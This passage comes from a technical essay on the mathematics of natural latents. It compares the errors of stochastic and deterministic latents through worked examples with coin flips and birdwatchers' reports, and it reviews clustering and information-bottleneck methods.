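Omitting the record of which flip was reported lowers the total by a fifth. With that record, as in "first flip, heads", someone who has seen only the second flip still has a good deal to learn from the first. Without it, part of their uncertainty is random, and the stochastic errors exclude that part because no observation can remove it. Some deliberate misreporting lowers the total further. Raising r from zero to 5.1% adds 0.067 bits because the report explains the flips' agreement less well, but it lowers the two redundancy errors by a combined 0.19 bits.

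Harwood and Gillen had tried to use mixtures like these for a general proof. When one mixes two latents without recording the choice, each redundancy error is at most the average of the original errors, because KL divergence is convex. They wanted a bound in the other direction, which would have shown that a mixture of deterministic latents can't be much better than the latents it combines. The "reverse Jensen" inequalities they tried gave a factor that can grow without limit, and the convexity argument doesn't cover the mediation error.

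### The equation for the optimum

The best misreporting rate comes from a fairly simple equation. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a post on the same conjecture, writes the mediation error in terms of mutual informations. For two observations this is

I(X;Y|Λ) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ) − I(Y;Λ).

The redundancy errors are I(X,Y;Λ) − I(Y;Λ) and I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ), so the stochastic total is

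I(X;Y) + 3I(X,Y;Λ) − 2I(X;Λ) − 2I(Y;Λ).

For the random report, the pair of flips is informative only when they match, so I(X,Y;Λ) = (1 − q)(1 − h(r)). The report differs from any particular flip with probability a = q/2 + (1 − q)r, so I(X;Λ) and I(Y;Λ) are both 1 − h(a). The total becomes

T(r) = 1 − h(q) + 3(1 − q)(1 − h(r)) − 4(1 − h(a)).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

((1 − r)/r)³ = ((1 − a)/a)⁴.

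Since a is a linear function of r, clearing the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree 7 in r. One root is always r = ½, the pure-noise latent, and dividing it out leaves a polynomial of degree 6. This agrees with Harwood and Gillen's Mathematica result, in which the optimum is the second root of a degree-6 polynomial whose coefficients are degree-4 polynomials in the correlation parameter.

The same formula shows when a report lowers the total. When r is close to ½, 1 − h(r) is proportional to (½ − r)², and ½ − a = (1 − q)(½ − r). A slightly informative report therefore changes the total by a positive multiple of 3(1 − q) − 4(1 − q)². This is negative only if q < ¼, which corresponds to k < 0.146. For larger k, even a slightly informative report raises the redundancy error more than it lowers the mediation error.

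### A jump and a gradual change

The two standards thus behave very differently as the coin becomes fairer. The table gives the best totals in bits. The misreporting rates come from the equation above, and the deterministic column covers functions of the flips.

| k | Best misreporting rate r | Best stochastic total | Best deterministic total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.110 | 0.140 (copy) | 1.28 |
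| 0.05 | 3.9% | 0.265 | 0.453 (copy) | 1.71 |
| 0.0584 | 5.1% | 0.275 | 0.500 (copy or constant) | 1.82 |
| 0.08 | 9.1% | 0.282 | 0.397 (constant) | 1.41 |
| 0.10 | 14.4% | 0.268 | 0.320 (constant) | 1.19 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0.181 | 0.181 (constant) | 1 |

The best function of the flips is a copy of one flip, with one bit of entropy, up to k = 0.0584. Just past that point, it is a constant, with zero entropy. The total error doesn't jump, because the two latents have equal total error at the switch, but all of it moves from redundancy to mediation.

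The best stochastic latent, by contrast, changes smoothly at k = 0.0584. Its misreporting rate is already above 5% there and keeps rising until it reaches 50% at k = 0.146, where the report is indistinguishable from noise. Physicists draw a similar distinction between phase transitions. Water boils abruptly, whereas a heated magnet loses its magnetization gradually and has none left at a definite temperature.

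The comment on *Redux* attributes the difference to the convexity of the region of achievable stochastic errors, which allows arbitrarily small steps through it. Functions of the two flips have no such intermediate cases, because there are only fifteen ways to divide four cells into groups, and each gives one fixed combination of errors. This also makes it hard to write a single rule that constructs the right deterministic latent on both sides of the switch.

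This problem directly affects the proposal in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* for getting from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one. The post treats the latent's entropy as the setting that trades mediation error against redundancy error. It shows that a deterministic latent would do nearly as well as a stochastic one if it carried the same information about X, about Y and about the pair. According to the post, it remains to be proved that such a latent exists, at least up to a small error.

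For two flips, no function of the pair closely matches the best stochastic latent. At the switch, that latent carries 0.631 bits about the pair and 0.530 bits about each flip. The function closest to it in entropy has 0.610 bits. This function distinguishes heads–tails from tails–heads but gives the two matching outcomes the same value, so it carries only 0.110 bits about each flip. Any proof along these lines has to allow for a sizeable loss, at least when the errors are as large as they are here.

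### How much Harwood and Gillen proved

After finding the formula for the best r, Harwood and Gillen checked whether any small change to the latent would reduce the total error, including changes that leave the one-parameter family. They calculated the error's gradient and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and showed that all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive, so every small change to a cell's probability increases the total error. For weakly correlated flips, they did the same check on the constant latent.

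They divided the best deterministic total by this stochastic total and found a peak ratio of 1.81792. The closed forms give the same number and place the peak exactly at the switch, where the best deterministic total is also highest. For two-valued observations with fair marginals, the answer to the bounty question therefore seemed to be yes, with a factor of about 1.82.

They hadn't ruled out a quite different latent with a smaller stochastic total. They thought their solution was the global minimum, and expected that someone could confirm this by checking the other points where the gradient is zero. Confirming it would also require ruling out latents with more than two values.

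A theorem from communication theory closes this gap. *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (Yu, 2022) proves a conjecture that Gray and Wyner made in 1974 about sending two correlated sequences to two receivers over a shared channel and a private channel to each receiver. For fair bits that disagree with probability q, the theorem gives the smallest possible I(X,Y;Λ) when I(X;Λ) and I(Y;Λ) must each reach a given level. It allows latents with any number of values.

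Those three informations are all that the formula for the stochastic total contains, apart from the fixed I(X;Y). The rest of the argument, which neither Yu nor Harwood and Gillen give, takes three steps:

1. Take any latent and its mirror image, in which X and Y have changed places. Toss a fair coin to choose between them and record the choice. The total error is unchanged, and the new latent is equally informative about both flips, so only latents of that kind need checking.
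2. If such a latent is no more informative about each flip than the coin's identity, Yu's minimum is exactly (1 − q)(1 − h(r)), the value for the random report. If it is more informative, Yu's formula gives a total of at least 2[h(q) − h(a)] with a < k, which is worse than the coin's identity.
3. That leaves only r to choose. For q < ¼ the equation has one solution with r below ½, and this is the minimum. For q ≥ ¼ it has none, and the constant is best.

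So Harwood and Gillen's latent is the global optimum, and above k = 0.146 no stochastic latent of any kind beats the constant. For deterministic latents, the argument with the square of cells covers every function of the two flips. Harwood and Gillen also searched numerically over stochastic latents, but only two-valued ones, and again found nothing better than a copy or the constant.

### Searching larger tables

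The evidence in Harwood and Gillen's post is numerical for observations other than fair two-valued ones. They found that unequal marginals changed the curves somewhat, but they found no two-by-two table with a ratio above 1.82.

For three-by-three tables, an outer search used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new trial based on earlier results, to look for tables with a large ratio. For each table, an inner search looked for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but in those cases the inner search had stopped at a poor local optimum, a latent that no small change improves although a very different one is better.

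If the search misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, and a suspicious researcher will look again and find the mistake. Missing the best stochastic latent makes the ratio too low, which gives the researcher no reason to recheck the table. Harwood and Gillen report that local optima became a much worse problem as the tables grew.

The figure of 1.79 is below the true maximum for three-by-three tables. Any two-by-two table becomes a three-by-three table if we give each observation a third value with probability zero, or a tiny probability if the search requires positive ones. The true maximum must therefore be at least 1.818. Since the search missed this value, it may also have missed somewhat larger ratios.

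Harwood and Gillen took their results as moderately strong evidence that the conjecture holds in general, but said they had no promising approach to a proof. They were right about the conjecture, and a commenter on *Redux* has since raised the lower bound on C from 1.82 to 1.948.

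## Hundreds of flips: how much of the bias can be recovered

A single flip reveals little about a coin, but runs of hundreds of flips let us estimate its bias. We then have to decide how many digits of the bias a latent should keep.

In the discussion of the bounty, Harwood suggested an example with 32 coins, each with its own five-bit label from 00000 to 11111. The coin labelled 00000 never lands heads, the one labelled 11111 always does, and the chance of heads rises by 1/31 from each label to the next. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it 200 times, then another 200 times. X is the number of heads in the first 200 flips, and Y is the number in the second 200.

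The runs are independent given the label, but 200 flips aren't enough to identify it. The share of heads has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200), which is 0.035 for a coin near one half, while the biases of neighbouring coins differ by only 0.032. Even someone who knew the coin was one of the middle two, 01111 or 10000, would pick the right one only 68% of the time after 200 flips.

In Harwood's example, the outcome is 23 heads. By Bayes' rule, the label is then 00100 with probability 48%, 00011 with probability 40%, and otherwise most likely 00101. The first two bits are almost certainly 00, while the last is about equally likely to be 0 or 1. Harwood suggested discarding such noisy bits. The first bit alone would then be a deterministic latent almost as good as the full label, which was stochastic.

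Wentworth agreed that either run nearly determines the first bit, but objected that the runs are far from independent given that bit alone. If all you know is that the coin favours tails, 23 heads in one run is still a strong reason to expect about 23 in the other. A proof along these lines would have to show that some cutoff keeps both kinds of error low, which Wentworth thought was a good approach. Wentworth hadn't checked whether 200 flips were enough to identify the label. Another commenter plotted the 32 distributions and found that they overlap heavily. The commenter remarked that the overlap makes the example interesting, since with a million flips it would be practically the exact case.

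### How many bits to keep

Nobody in the discussion calculated the errors, but they follow from the binomial distribution. Let U(b) be the uncertainty about the first b bits of the label after one run, and V(b) the uncertainty after both. The deterministic redundancy errors are U(b), and the stochastic ones are U(b) − V(b). Because the full label makes the runs independent, the mediation error is

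(5 − b) − 2U(5) + V(5) + 2U(b) − V(b).

The table gives the results in bits. They rest partly on normal approximations, so the last digit may be off by one.

| Bits kept | Mediation error | Each redundancy error | Each deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87 | 0 | 0 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
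| 3 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 3.36 |

The second row shows Wentworth's objection, since the first bit leaves about 2 of the 2.87 shared bits unexplained. But Harwood's idea works well with a different cutoff. With three bits, the largest deterministic error is 0.53 bits, only 1.2 times the full label's largest stochastic error of 0.45 bits. Three bits also easily beat the constant, which is the best of the trivial latents.

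Most of the mediation error in the four-bit row comes from the ends of the range. Dropping the last bit merges a coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads 3% of the time, even though 200 flips nearly always distinguish them. It also merges 01110 with 01111, which differ in bias by the same amount, but 200 flips can barely distinguish those.

### A bias that can take any value

With 32 coins there are never more than five bits to find. Suppose instead that the bias p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The number of heads in n flips is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, so its entropy is log₂(n + 1). For a coin of known bias the entropy would be about ½ log₂(2πe·n·p(1 − p)). Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over p gives the information that n flips carry about the bias:

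½ log₂ n − 0.60 bits.

The standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many flips halve it and reveal one more binary digit of the bias. The constant agrees with a general formula of Clarke and Barron, quoted in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*. The constant depends only slightly on how the biases are distributed. *The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the most informative distribution of biases yields ½ ln(πn/2e) nats for large n, which is ½ log₂ n − 0.40 bits.

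A second run of the same length doubles n and so adds half a bit of information about the bias. That half bit is the redundancy error on each side, and it is the same for a thousand flips as for a billion. The true bias has no mediation error, so its total stochastic error tends to 1 bit. Its deterministic errors are infinite because no finite number of flips determines every digit of a real number.

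The two runs share about ½ log₂ n − 1.10 bits of information, which is what one run reveals about the bias minus the half bit that the other would add.

| Flips per run | Information about the bias | Shared by the runs | Stochastic total error of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 2,000,000 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1 |

The errors therefore become small only relative to the shared information. By the bounty's absolute standard, more flips do not make the coin's bias a better latent.

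In *Signatures of Infinity*, Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) show that for any smooth model with K unknown parameters, runs of M and N observations share about (K/2) log₂[MN/(M + N)] bits. The shared information grows this way because the uncertainty about each parameter falls by half a bit whenever the data double. The result goes back to *Predictability, complexity and learning*, where Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby also stress that this is only a small part of the information in the data. A sequence of 200 flips has about 147 bits of entropy on average, and fewer than 3 of those bits help to predict the next 200 flips.

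Each free parameter adds half a bit to each error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* opens with two runs of 1,000 rolls of a biased die and calls the bias, "to reasonable precision", a natural latent. A die has five free parameters, so the stochastic redundancy errors of its exact bias are about 2.5 bits each. If every possible bias is equally likely, the two runs share about 15 bits, so the bias is a good latent in relative terms, but its total error is 5 bits.

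### A finite set of coins

With a finite set of coins, the errors vanish. At 20,000 flips per run, neighbouring coins in Harwood's set are at least nine standard errors apart, and one run leaves less than 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the full label. The shared information stops growing at five bits. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) works through the smallest such case, a random choice between a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time. The past and future flips are related only through that choice, so they can share at most one bit.

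The difference only shows as n grows. Favano and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of flips, the distribution of biases that lets the flips reveal the most consists of finitely many coins, always including the two that land the same way every time. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) reports that for a single flip the set contains only those two coins, and the flip reveals exactly one bit. The number of coins in the set grows with the number of flips.

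### Rounding the bias to a grid

To get a deterministic latent for a continuous bias, we have to discard some of its digits. Let Γ be the first run's share of heads, rounded to a grid. The first run determines Γ, so H(Γ|X) = 0. The second run leaves some uncertainty about Γ, because its share of heads usually differs a little from the first run's.

How wide should the cells be? The standard error is the natural unit, and since it shrinks towards 0 and 1, the cells should be narrower there. Measured in standard errors, the whole range of biases is π√n long, as Mattingly and colleagues calculate, so the number of biases that n flips can tell apart grows as √n. If the cells are w standard errors wide and n is large, the mediation error is

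log₂ w − ½ log₂(4πe) + H(Γ|Y).

This formula and the figures below come from treating the errors of both runs as normally distributed. They don't depend on n.

| Cell width in standard errors | Width near a bias of one half | Mediation error | H(Γ\|Y) | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/√n | 0.11 | 1.66 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.5/√n | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5/√n | 1.14 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
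| 20 | 10/√n | 1.96 | 0.18 | 2.14 |

The best width is about five standard errors. With 200 flips, that width gives about nine cells, close to the eight that the three-bit cutoff produced. The total of 1.25 bits is not much worse than the 1 bit for the true bias under the easier stochastic standard.

But the true bias is not the best stochastic latent either, for the same reason that the coin's identity wasn't the best with two flips. The post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* analyses pairs of normally distributed observations, which long runs of flips come to resemble. It finds that when the observations are almost identical, a latent with no mediation error can't have redundancy errors below half a bit each, so the true bias is as good as any latent with no mediation error. Allowing a small mediation error lowers the total error. One latent that does this is the average of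 the two runs' shares of heads, plus normal noise with 1.5 times the variance of a single run's share. All three of its stochastic errors equal 1 − ½ log₂ 3, or 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62.

The grid's deterministic total is about twice that. This doesn't show that the comparison constant C is as large as 2, because some other function of the flips might do better than a grid.

Rounding is essential here because extra digits would increase the mediation error. The total number of heads in both runs gives the most precise estimate of the bias, but anyone who knows the total and one run's count can subtract to get the other. For a coin near one half and runs of 200 flips, using the total as the latent creates a mediation error of about 4.4 bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the same warning about the exact average frequencies of a series of die rolls.

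### The cost of the boundaries

Nearly all of H(Γ|Y) comes from estimates close to a boundary between cells. If the second run's share of heads is exactly on a boundary, the first run's share is equally likely to be on either side, and the uncertainty is a full bit. It falls to 0.40 bits two standard errors from the boundary and 0.02 bits at four. The 23 heads in Harwood's example are close to a boundary. The two most likely labels, 00011 and 00100, are neighbours, but they differ in the third bit, so a cutoff at three bits puts them in different cells.

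Moving the boundaries only changes which coins have a bias close to one. *The Price of List Replicability* (Chen, Bastan and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that estimate a coin's bias and should give the same answer when someone repeats the experiment. No method can do this reliably for every coin. The chance of any particular answer changes gradually with the bias, but an accurate answer for a bias of 0.1 is wrong for 0.9, so for some bias in between, the method can't reliably repeat its answer. Rounding to a grid does limit the possible answers to two, and therefore the uncertainty to at most one bit, provided that the cells are wide enough compared with the estimation error.

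The problem is worse with several coins, because the biases of d coins can lie near a corner where 2^d cells meet, which allows up to d bits of uncertainty. A better partition reduces the number of possible answers to d + 1, but Chen and colleagues prove that this requires about d times as many flips, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Wider cells make boundary cases rarer. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) uses a grid with a random offset. If two estimates are both within α of the truth, they are at most 2α apart, so a boundary falls between them with probability at most 2α divided by the cell width. Making disagreement ten times rarer therefore requires cells ten times as wide. For a latent, this adds about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits to the mediation error, because both runs carry information about where the bias lies within the wider cell. With a fixed number of flips,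 no cell width makes both the chance of disagreement and the mediation error small.

### Two medians of 1,000 flips

The coarsest useful grid has a single boundary, at one half. Wentworth and Lorell used it for a numerical example in their early work on the mathematics of natural latents. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely beforehand. Alice flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of her flips, which is the side that came up more often. Bob does the same with another 1,000 flips.

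The two medians nearly always agree. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that Bob's flips leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's median, and they checked this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half. Those biases make up 6% of the range, and the median is uncertain by up to one bit there, so the average uncertainty is at most about 0.06 bits.

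The example illustrates a theorem about mediators. If a latent makes two observations independent, it must contain nearly all of any information that one can get from either observation alone. The coin's bias makes the two sets of flips independent, so someone who knows the bias should be able to predict Alice's median. The general form of the theorem allows an error of 0.12 bits here, and a more careful calculation reduces this to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

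Used as a latent by itself, the median has the same weakness as the first bit of Harwood's labels. Two runs of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. Its mediation error is about 2.9 bits, and this error grows with longer runs even though the medians agree more often.

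## Building the latent by clustering

Rounding a coin's bias to a grid is simple because biases are numbers, and nearby biases produce similar flips. The values of a general latent are only labels, with no order or spacing. Deciding which values to merge therefore requires looking at what each value predicts about X and Y, or at what each pair of observations implies about the latent. People who attempted the bounty tried both.

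We can run both methods on a small example. A bird is equally likely to be an owl or a finch, and equally likely to be male or female. Two birdwatchers each report its kind and its sex. Each is right about the kind 99% of the time and about the sex 75% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. X is the first report, Y is the second, and Λ is the bird's true kind and sex. The table gives the probability of each pair of reports.

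| | Owl, male | Owl, female | Finch, male | Finch, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, male | 0.153 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Owl, female | 0.092 | 0.153 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Finch, male | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.153 | 0.092 |
| Finch, female | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.092 | 0.153 |

The reports share 0.905 bits, of which only 0.046 are about the sex, so a sensible latent would keep the kind and drop the sex.

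### Merging values of the latent

In the discussion of the bounty, Wentworth suggested a precision cutoff:

1. For each value λ, write down the distribution P(X,Y|λ) that it predicts.
2. Round these probabilities to a limited precision, and call the rounded distribution g(λ).
3. Merge all values of Λ that have the same g(λ). The new latent is g(Λ).

Merging values with identical predictions would lose nothing, because such values differ only in irrelevant noise. Rounding loses some information, and Wentworth gave an inequality that limits the loss:

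E[D(P(X,Y|Λ) ‖ P(X,Y|g(Λ)))] ≤ E[D(P(X,Y|Λ) ‖ g(Λ))].

On the left, we forecast X and Y by conditioning on g(Λ), while on the right we use the rounded distribution g(Λ) itself as the forecast. Conditioning gives the best forecast possible from g(Λ) alone, so using the rounded distribution directly can't do better.

We can control the right-hand side by rounding each log₂-probability down to a multiple of δ and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Rounding lowers each logarithm by less than δ, and rescaling cannot lower it further, so the divergence is at most δ bits.

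In the bird example, suppose the rounding is so coarse that owls of both sexes get the prediction for a male owl, and finches of both sexes get the prediction for a male finch. The right-hand side is 0.79 bits, but the left-hand side is only 0.33 bits, because someone who knows that the bird is an owl of unknown sex can make a better forecast than the one for a male owl.

The left-hand side is also the information about X and Y that merging discards, I(X,Y;Λ|g(Λ)). By the chain rule, the mediation error rises by at most this amount. The stochastic redundancy errors can't rise, because g(Λ) is a function of Λ. With a fine enough cutoff, merging therefore turns a good stochastic latent into another good one with fewer values. The table gives the results for the birds, in bits.

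| What the latent keeps | Mediation error | Each deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic total | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and sex | 0 | 0.892 | 0.405 | 1.784 |
| Kind | 0.046 | 0.081 | 0.165 | 0.207 |
| Nothing | 0.905 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Merging the sexes cuts the deterministic total by almost 90%, but Wentworth's inequality doesn't guarantee this. The inequality only bounds the mediation error, so we still have to prove that g(Λ) has little entropy given X alone or Y alone.

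Another participant sketched a way to fill this gap:

1. For each λ, take the separate predictions P(X|λ) and P(Y|λ).
2. Divide the space of distributions over X into small balls, for instance in total variation distance, and do the same for Y.
3. Replace λ with two labels, one for the ball that contains P(X|λ) and one for the ball that contains P(Y|λ).

Suppose someone has seen Y. Since the redundancy error is small, learning Λ would barely change their forecast of X. Since the mediation error is small, their forecast after learning Λ would be close to P(X|Λ). All values of Λ that are still plausible must therefore give nearly the same prediction about X, so they should fall into one ball or a few neighbouring ones. The participant had fully worked this out only for latents without errors. In the approximate case, the plausible predictions can straddle boundaries between balls. For example,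 if the possible biases of a coin are divided into a grid, the plausible estimates can fall on both sides of a grid line.

A third participant wanted to cluster the values of Λ by KL divergence, but worried about values that imply similar distributions for Y and different ones for X. If several of these values remained plausible after observing X, the cluster would still be uncertain. The participant argued that redundancy makes this unlikely, because X would then provide information about Λ that Y doesn't, but gave no bound in bits.

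### Clustering the observations

The same participant also tried the reverse, which was to cluster the observations by what they imply about Λ:

1. For each pair (x, y), calculate the posterior P(Λ|x,y).
2. Group pairs with similar posteriors, so that the average divergence D(P(Λ|X,Y) ‖ P(Λ|Γ)) is small, where Γ is the label of the group.
3. Use Γ as the new latent.

Γ is a function of (X,Y), so this removes all the randomness that the two observations together can't settle.

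Wentworth at first expected the method to fail because knowing Γ makes many observations impossible, and a KL divergence is infinite if its second distribution gives zero probability to something that can happen. Wentworth recommended functions of Λ instead. After another participant questioned this, Wentworth withdrew the objection and said that functions of the observations were probably the right choice. In the mediation error, the second distribution is P(x|γ)P(y|γ), which is zero only if x or y never occurs with γ. In that case the pair (x, y) never occurs with γ either, so its term contributes nothing.

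The sixteen pairs of bird reports give nine different posteriors, because the posterior depends only on how many of the two reports say "owl" and how many say "male". The table compares four ways of grouping the pairs.

| Groups | Mediation error | Each deterministic redundancy error | Deterministic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine: one for each posterior | 0.395 | 1.095 | 2.584 |
| Three: both say owl, both say finch, or they disagree | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.346 |
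| Two: both say owl, or not | 0.046 | 0.070 | 0.186 |
| One | 0.905 | 0 | 0.905 |

The nine groups preserve everything the reports say about Λ, yet they have the worst score. Even their mediation error is large. If Γ records that exactly one watcher said "male", anyone who reads one report can infer what the other says about the sex. The participant had thought that the mediation error would be small automatically, as long as Γ kept nearly all the information about Λ. The chain rule gives a weaker guarantee:

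I(X;Y|Γ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(X,Y;Λ|Γ) + H(Γ|Y).

The first term on the right is the original latent's mediation error, and the second is the quantity that the grouping keeps small. The third is one of the deterministic redundancy errors. The only missing step is therefore to show that X alone and Y alone each nearly determine the group.

The participant's idea for this step was that seeing the second observation, Y, hardly changes the posterior. That change, measured in KL divergence, is the redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X). If it is small, the posterior based on X alone should usually fall into the same group as the posterior based on both X and Y.

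But a small movement can still cross a boundary. The movement may also be much larger than the error, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small distance. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of ε bits allows an average movement of up to 0.59√ε in total variation distance. For ε = 0.0001 that is 0.0059, or 59 times ε. A proof based on these distances alone would give a bound that shrinks more slowly than ε, but the bounty was for a bound that is a constant multiple of ε.

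With zero errors, the posterior depends only on which block the pair is in. Λ determines the block, so two different posteriors can't both give positive probability to the same value of Λ. They are therefore as far apart as two distributions can be, and no boundary needs to run close to either. Extending this to small errors would require a proof that the posteriors mostly form well-separated groups, which nobody in the discussion gave.

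### Choosing the number of clusters

Two groups work best for the bird data because the watchers are poor judges of sex. By the two-flip calculation, if their accuracy rose above about 94%, it would be better to record the sex too. At that point the best choice switches abruptly from ignoring the sex to copying one watcher's report of it, although the predictions and posteriors change only gradually.

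A clustering rule therefore needs a threshold, but no fixed distance works for every distribution. For the two-flip coin with k = 0.03, the two values of the latent make predictions that are 0.94 apart in total variation distance, and merging them raises the deterministic total from 0.389 to 0.680 bits. For the long runs of flips, the best grid puts biases up to five standard errors apart in the same cell, although the predictions for biases that far apart are 0.9996 apart. A fixed radius small enough to separate the two values in the first example would also split the cells of the best grid.

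The commenter who introduced the two-flip test case looked for a construction that would switch at the right point, but didn't find one using functions of Λ or functions of the flips. Their last idea was a ball whose radius varies with the distribution, but they didn't know how to calculate the radius and wondered whether a constructive approach was feasible.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes to fix the new latent's entropy instead of a radius:

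1. Calculate I(X,Y;Λ), the information that the old latent carries about the pair.
2. Among functions Γ of the pair with that much entropy, choose the one with the largest I(X;Γ) + I(Y;Γ).

When Γ also matches the old latent's information about X and about Y, which isn't always possible, the post bounds each deterministic redundancy error by twice the largest stochastic one. The chain rule gives a tighter bound, because the deterministic error H(Γ|X) equals I(X,Y;Λ) − I(X;Λ), which is the old redundancy error I(Λ;Y|X).

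The target also depends on how much useless detail the old latent contains. The bird's kind and sex together carry 1.31 bits about the reports, so the rule sets the function's target entropy at 1.31 bits. If the old latent were the kind alone, the target would be 0.98 bits, much closer to the entropy of the good two-group latent.

For weakly correlated flips, the constant latent does as well as the best stochastic one. This applies to the watchers' reports of the sex, which disagree more than a quarter of the time. Harwood saw the result as a hopeful sign for larger tables.

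### A latent that is already a single bit

One commenter on the bounty post offered an example in which the latent has nothing left to round. Let Y′ be a fair bit and let X′ be a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.44, Z′ is a copy of X′, and otherwise it is an independent draw with the same odds. The observations are

A = X′ ⊕ Y′ and B = Z′ ⊕ Y′,

where ⊕ (exclusive or, or XOR) gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The latent is Y′.

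Each observation is the opposite of Y′ 90% of the time, so the example is like the bathroom one, except that the mirror and the skin tend to be wrong together. The commenter at first overlooked this and wrote that Y′ makes A and B independent, then corrected the mistake after another reader noticed it. The mediation error of Y′ is 0.089 bits, and each stochastic redundancy error is 0.091 bits.

The commenter compared Y′ under the stochastic standard with seven deterministic candidates: X′, Y′, Z′, A, B, A ⊕ B and X′ ⊕ Y′ ⊕ Z′. Each candidate's largest error was more than five times that of Y′ under the stochastic standard. A precision cutoff can't help, because it can only keep Y′, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty after either observation, or merge the two values of Y′, which leaves a mediation error of 0.528 bits.

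Another reader got a lower ratio by clustering the observations. The latent "A and B are both 1" groups the pairs by their posteriors, and it reduced the ratio to about 2.5. The reader then searched over other distributions of the three bits and easily found distributions with a ratio above 5, even when the candidate latents included both this one and "at least one of A and B is 1".

These ratios all compare largest errors. The total error for Y′ can be up to three times its largest error, so the ratios imply only a ratio above 5/3 for total errors, and only against the candidates on the list.

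In the original example, the totals are 0.271 bits for Y′ and 0.472 bits for a copy of A, a ratio of 1.74. No function of A and B has a smaller total than the copy, because A and B are two flips of a coin with k = 0.053. Y′ belongs to the family of random reports that Harwood and Gillen found in their numerical search. Its misreporting rate is 5.5% and the best rate for this coin is 4.3%, so Y′ is close to the best stochastic latent. For any fair A and B, the best total for a function of them is at most 1.82 times the best total for a stochastic latent.

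### The deterministic information bottleneck

Algorithms already exist for related problems, and most of them work directly from the observations without needing a latent to start from. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, compresses X into a summary that keeps information about Y. It usually assigns each x to clusters only with certain probabilities. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, changed the objective to

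H(Γ) − βI(Γ;Y),

where Γ is the cluster and β sets how much the information about Y matters. They replaced the usual measure of compression, I(X;Γ), with the entropy of Γ. Their algorithm then gives each x a definite cluster, although they hadn't required this. It works as follows:

1. Put each value x in a cluster of its own.
2. For each cluster γ, calculate its probability and its forecast P(Y|γ).
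3. Move each x to the cluster with the largest value of log P(γ) − βD(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|γ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The first term in step 3 favours large clusters, and the second favours clusters whose forecast is close to that of x. If the input is the pair (X,Y) and the target is Λ, this becomes a version of the posterior clustering above.

With X as the input and Y as the target, the objective is closely related to the errors of a natural latent. Since Γ is a function of X, H(Γ|X) is zero. The other redundancy error is H(Γ) − I(Γ;Y), and the mediation error is I(X;Y) − I(Γ;Y). The deterministic total is therefore

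I(X;Y) + H(Γ) − 2I(Γ;Y).

At β = 2, minimizing the bottleneck objective therefore means finding the function of X with the smallest deterministic total, which also determines the number of clusters. There are only fifteen ways to group the first watcher's four possible reports. The best way is to group them by kind and ignore sex, which gives a total of 0.186 bits.

The algorithm may miss this answer. If each of the four reports starts in its own cluster, all the clusters are the same size and each report fits its own cluster perfectly. No report moves, whatever the value of β, and the total stays at 1.095 bits. Starting with fewer clusters can avoid the problem, but Strouse and Schwab advise starting with many because an empty cluster never comes back into use. They also say they haven't proved that their algorithm's solution minimizes the objective. In their tests on random tables with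 256 values of X and 32 of Y, the algorithm scored far better on the new objective than the original bottleneck did and ran two to five times as fast. Even if the minimization were perfect, we wouldn't know how the result compares with the best stochastic latent.

*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) states the task in an equivalent form, as choosing the function of X that keeps the most information about Y within a limit on the function's entropy. This form is useful for anyone who scores latents by their largest error, because no single β is then right and they have to compare many trade-offs. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that varying β in the original bottleneck can't recover the full range of trade-offs if Y is a function of X. The problem persists approximately if Y is nearly a function of X.

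### Searching for a simple mediator

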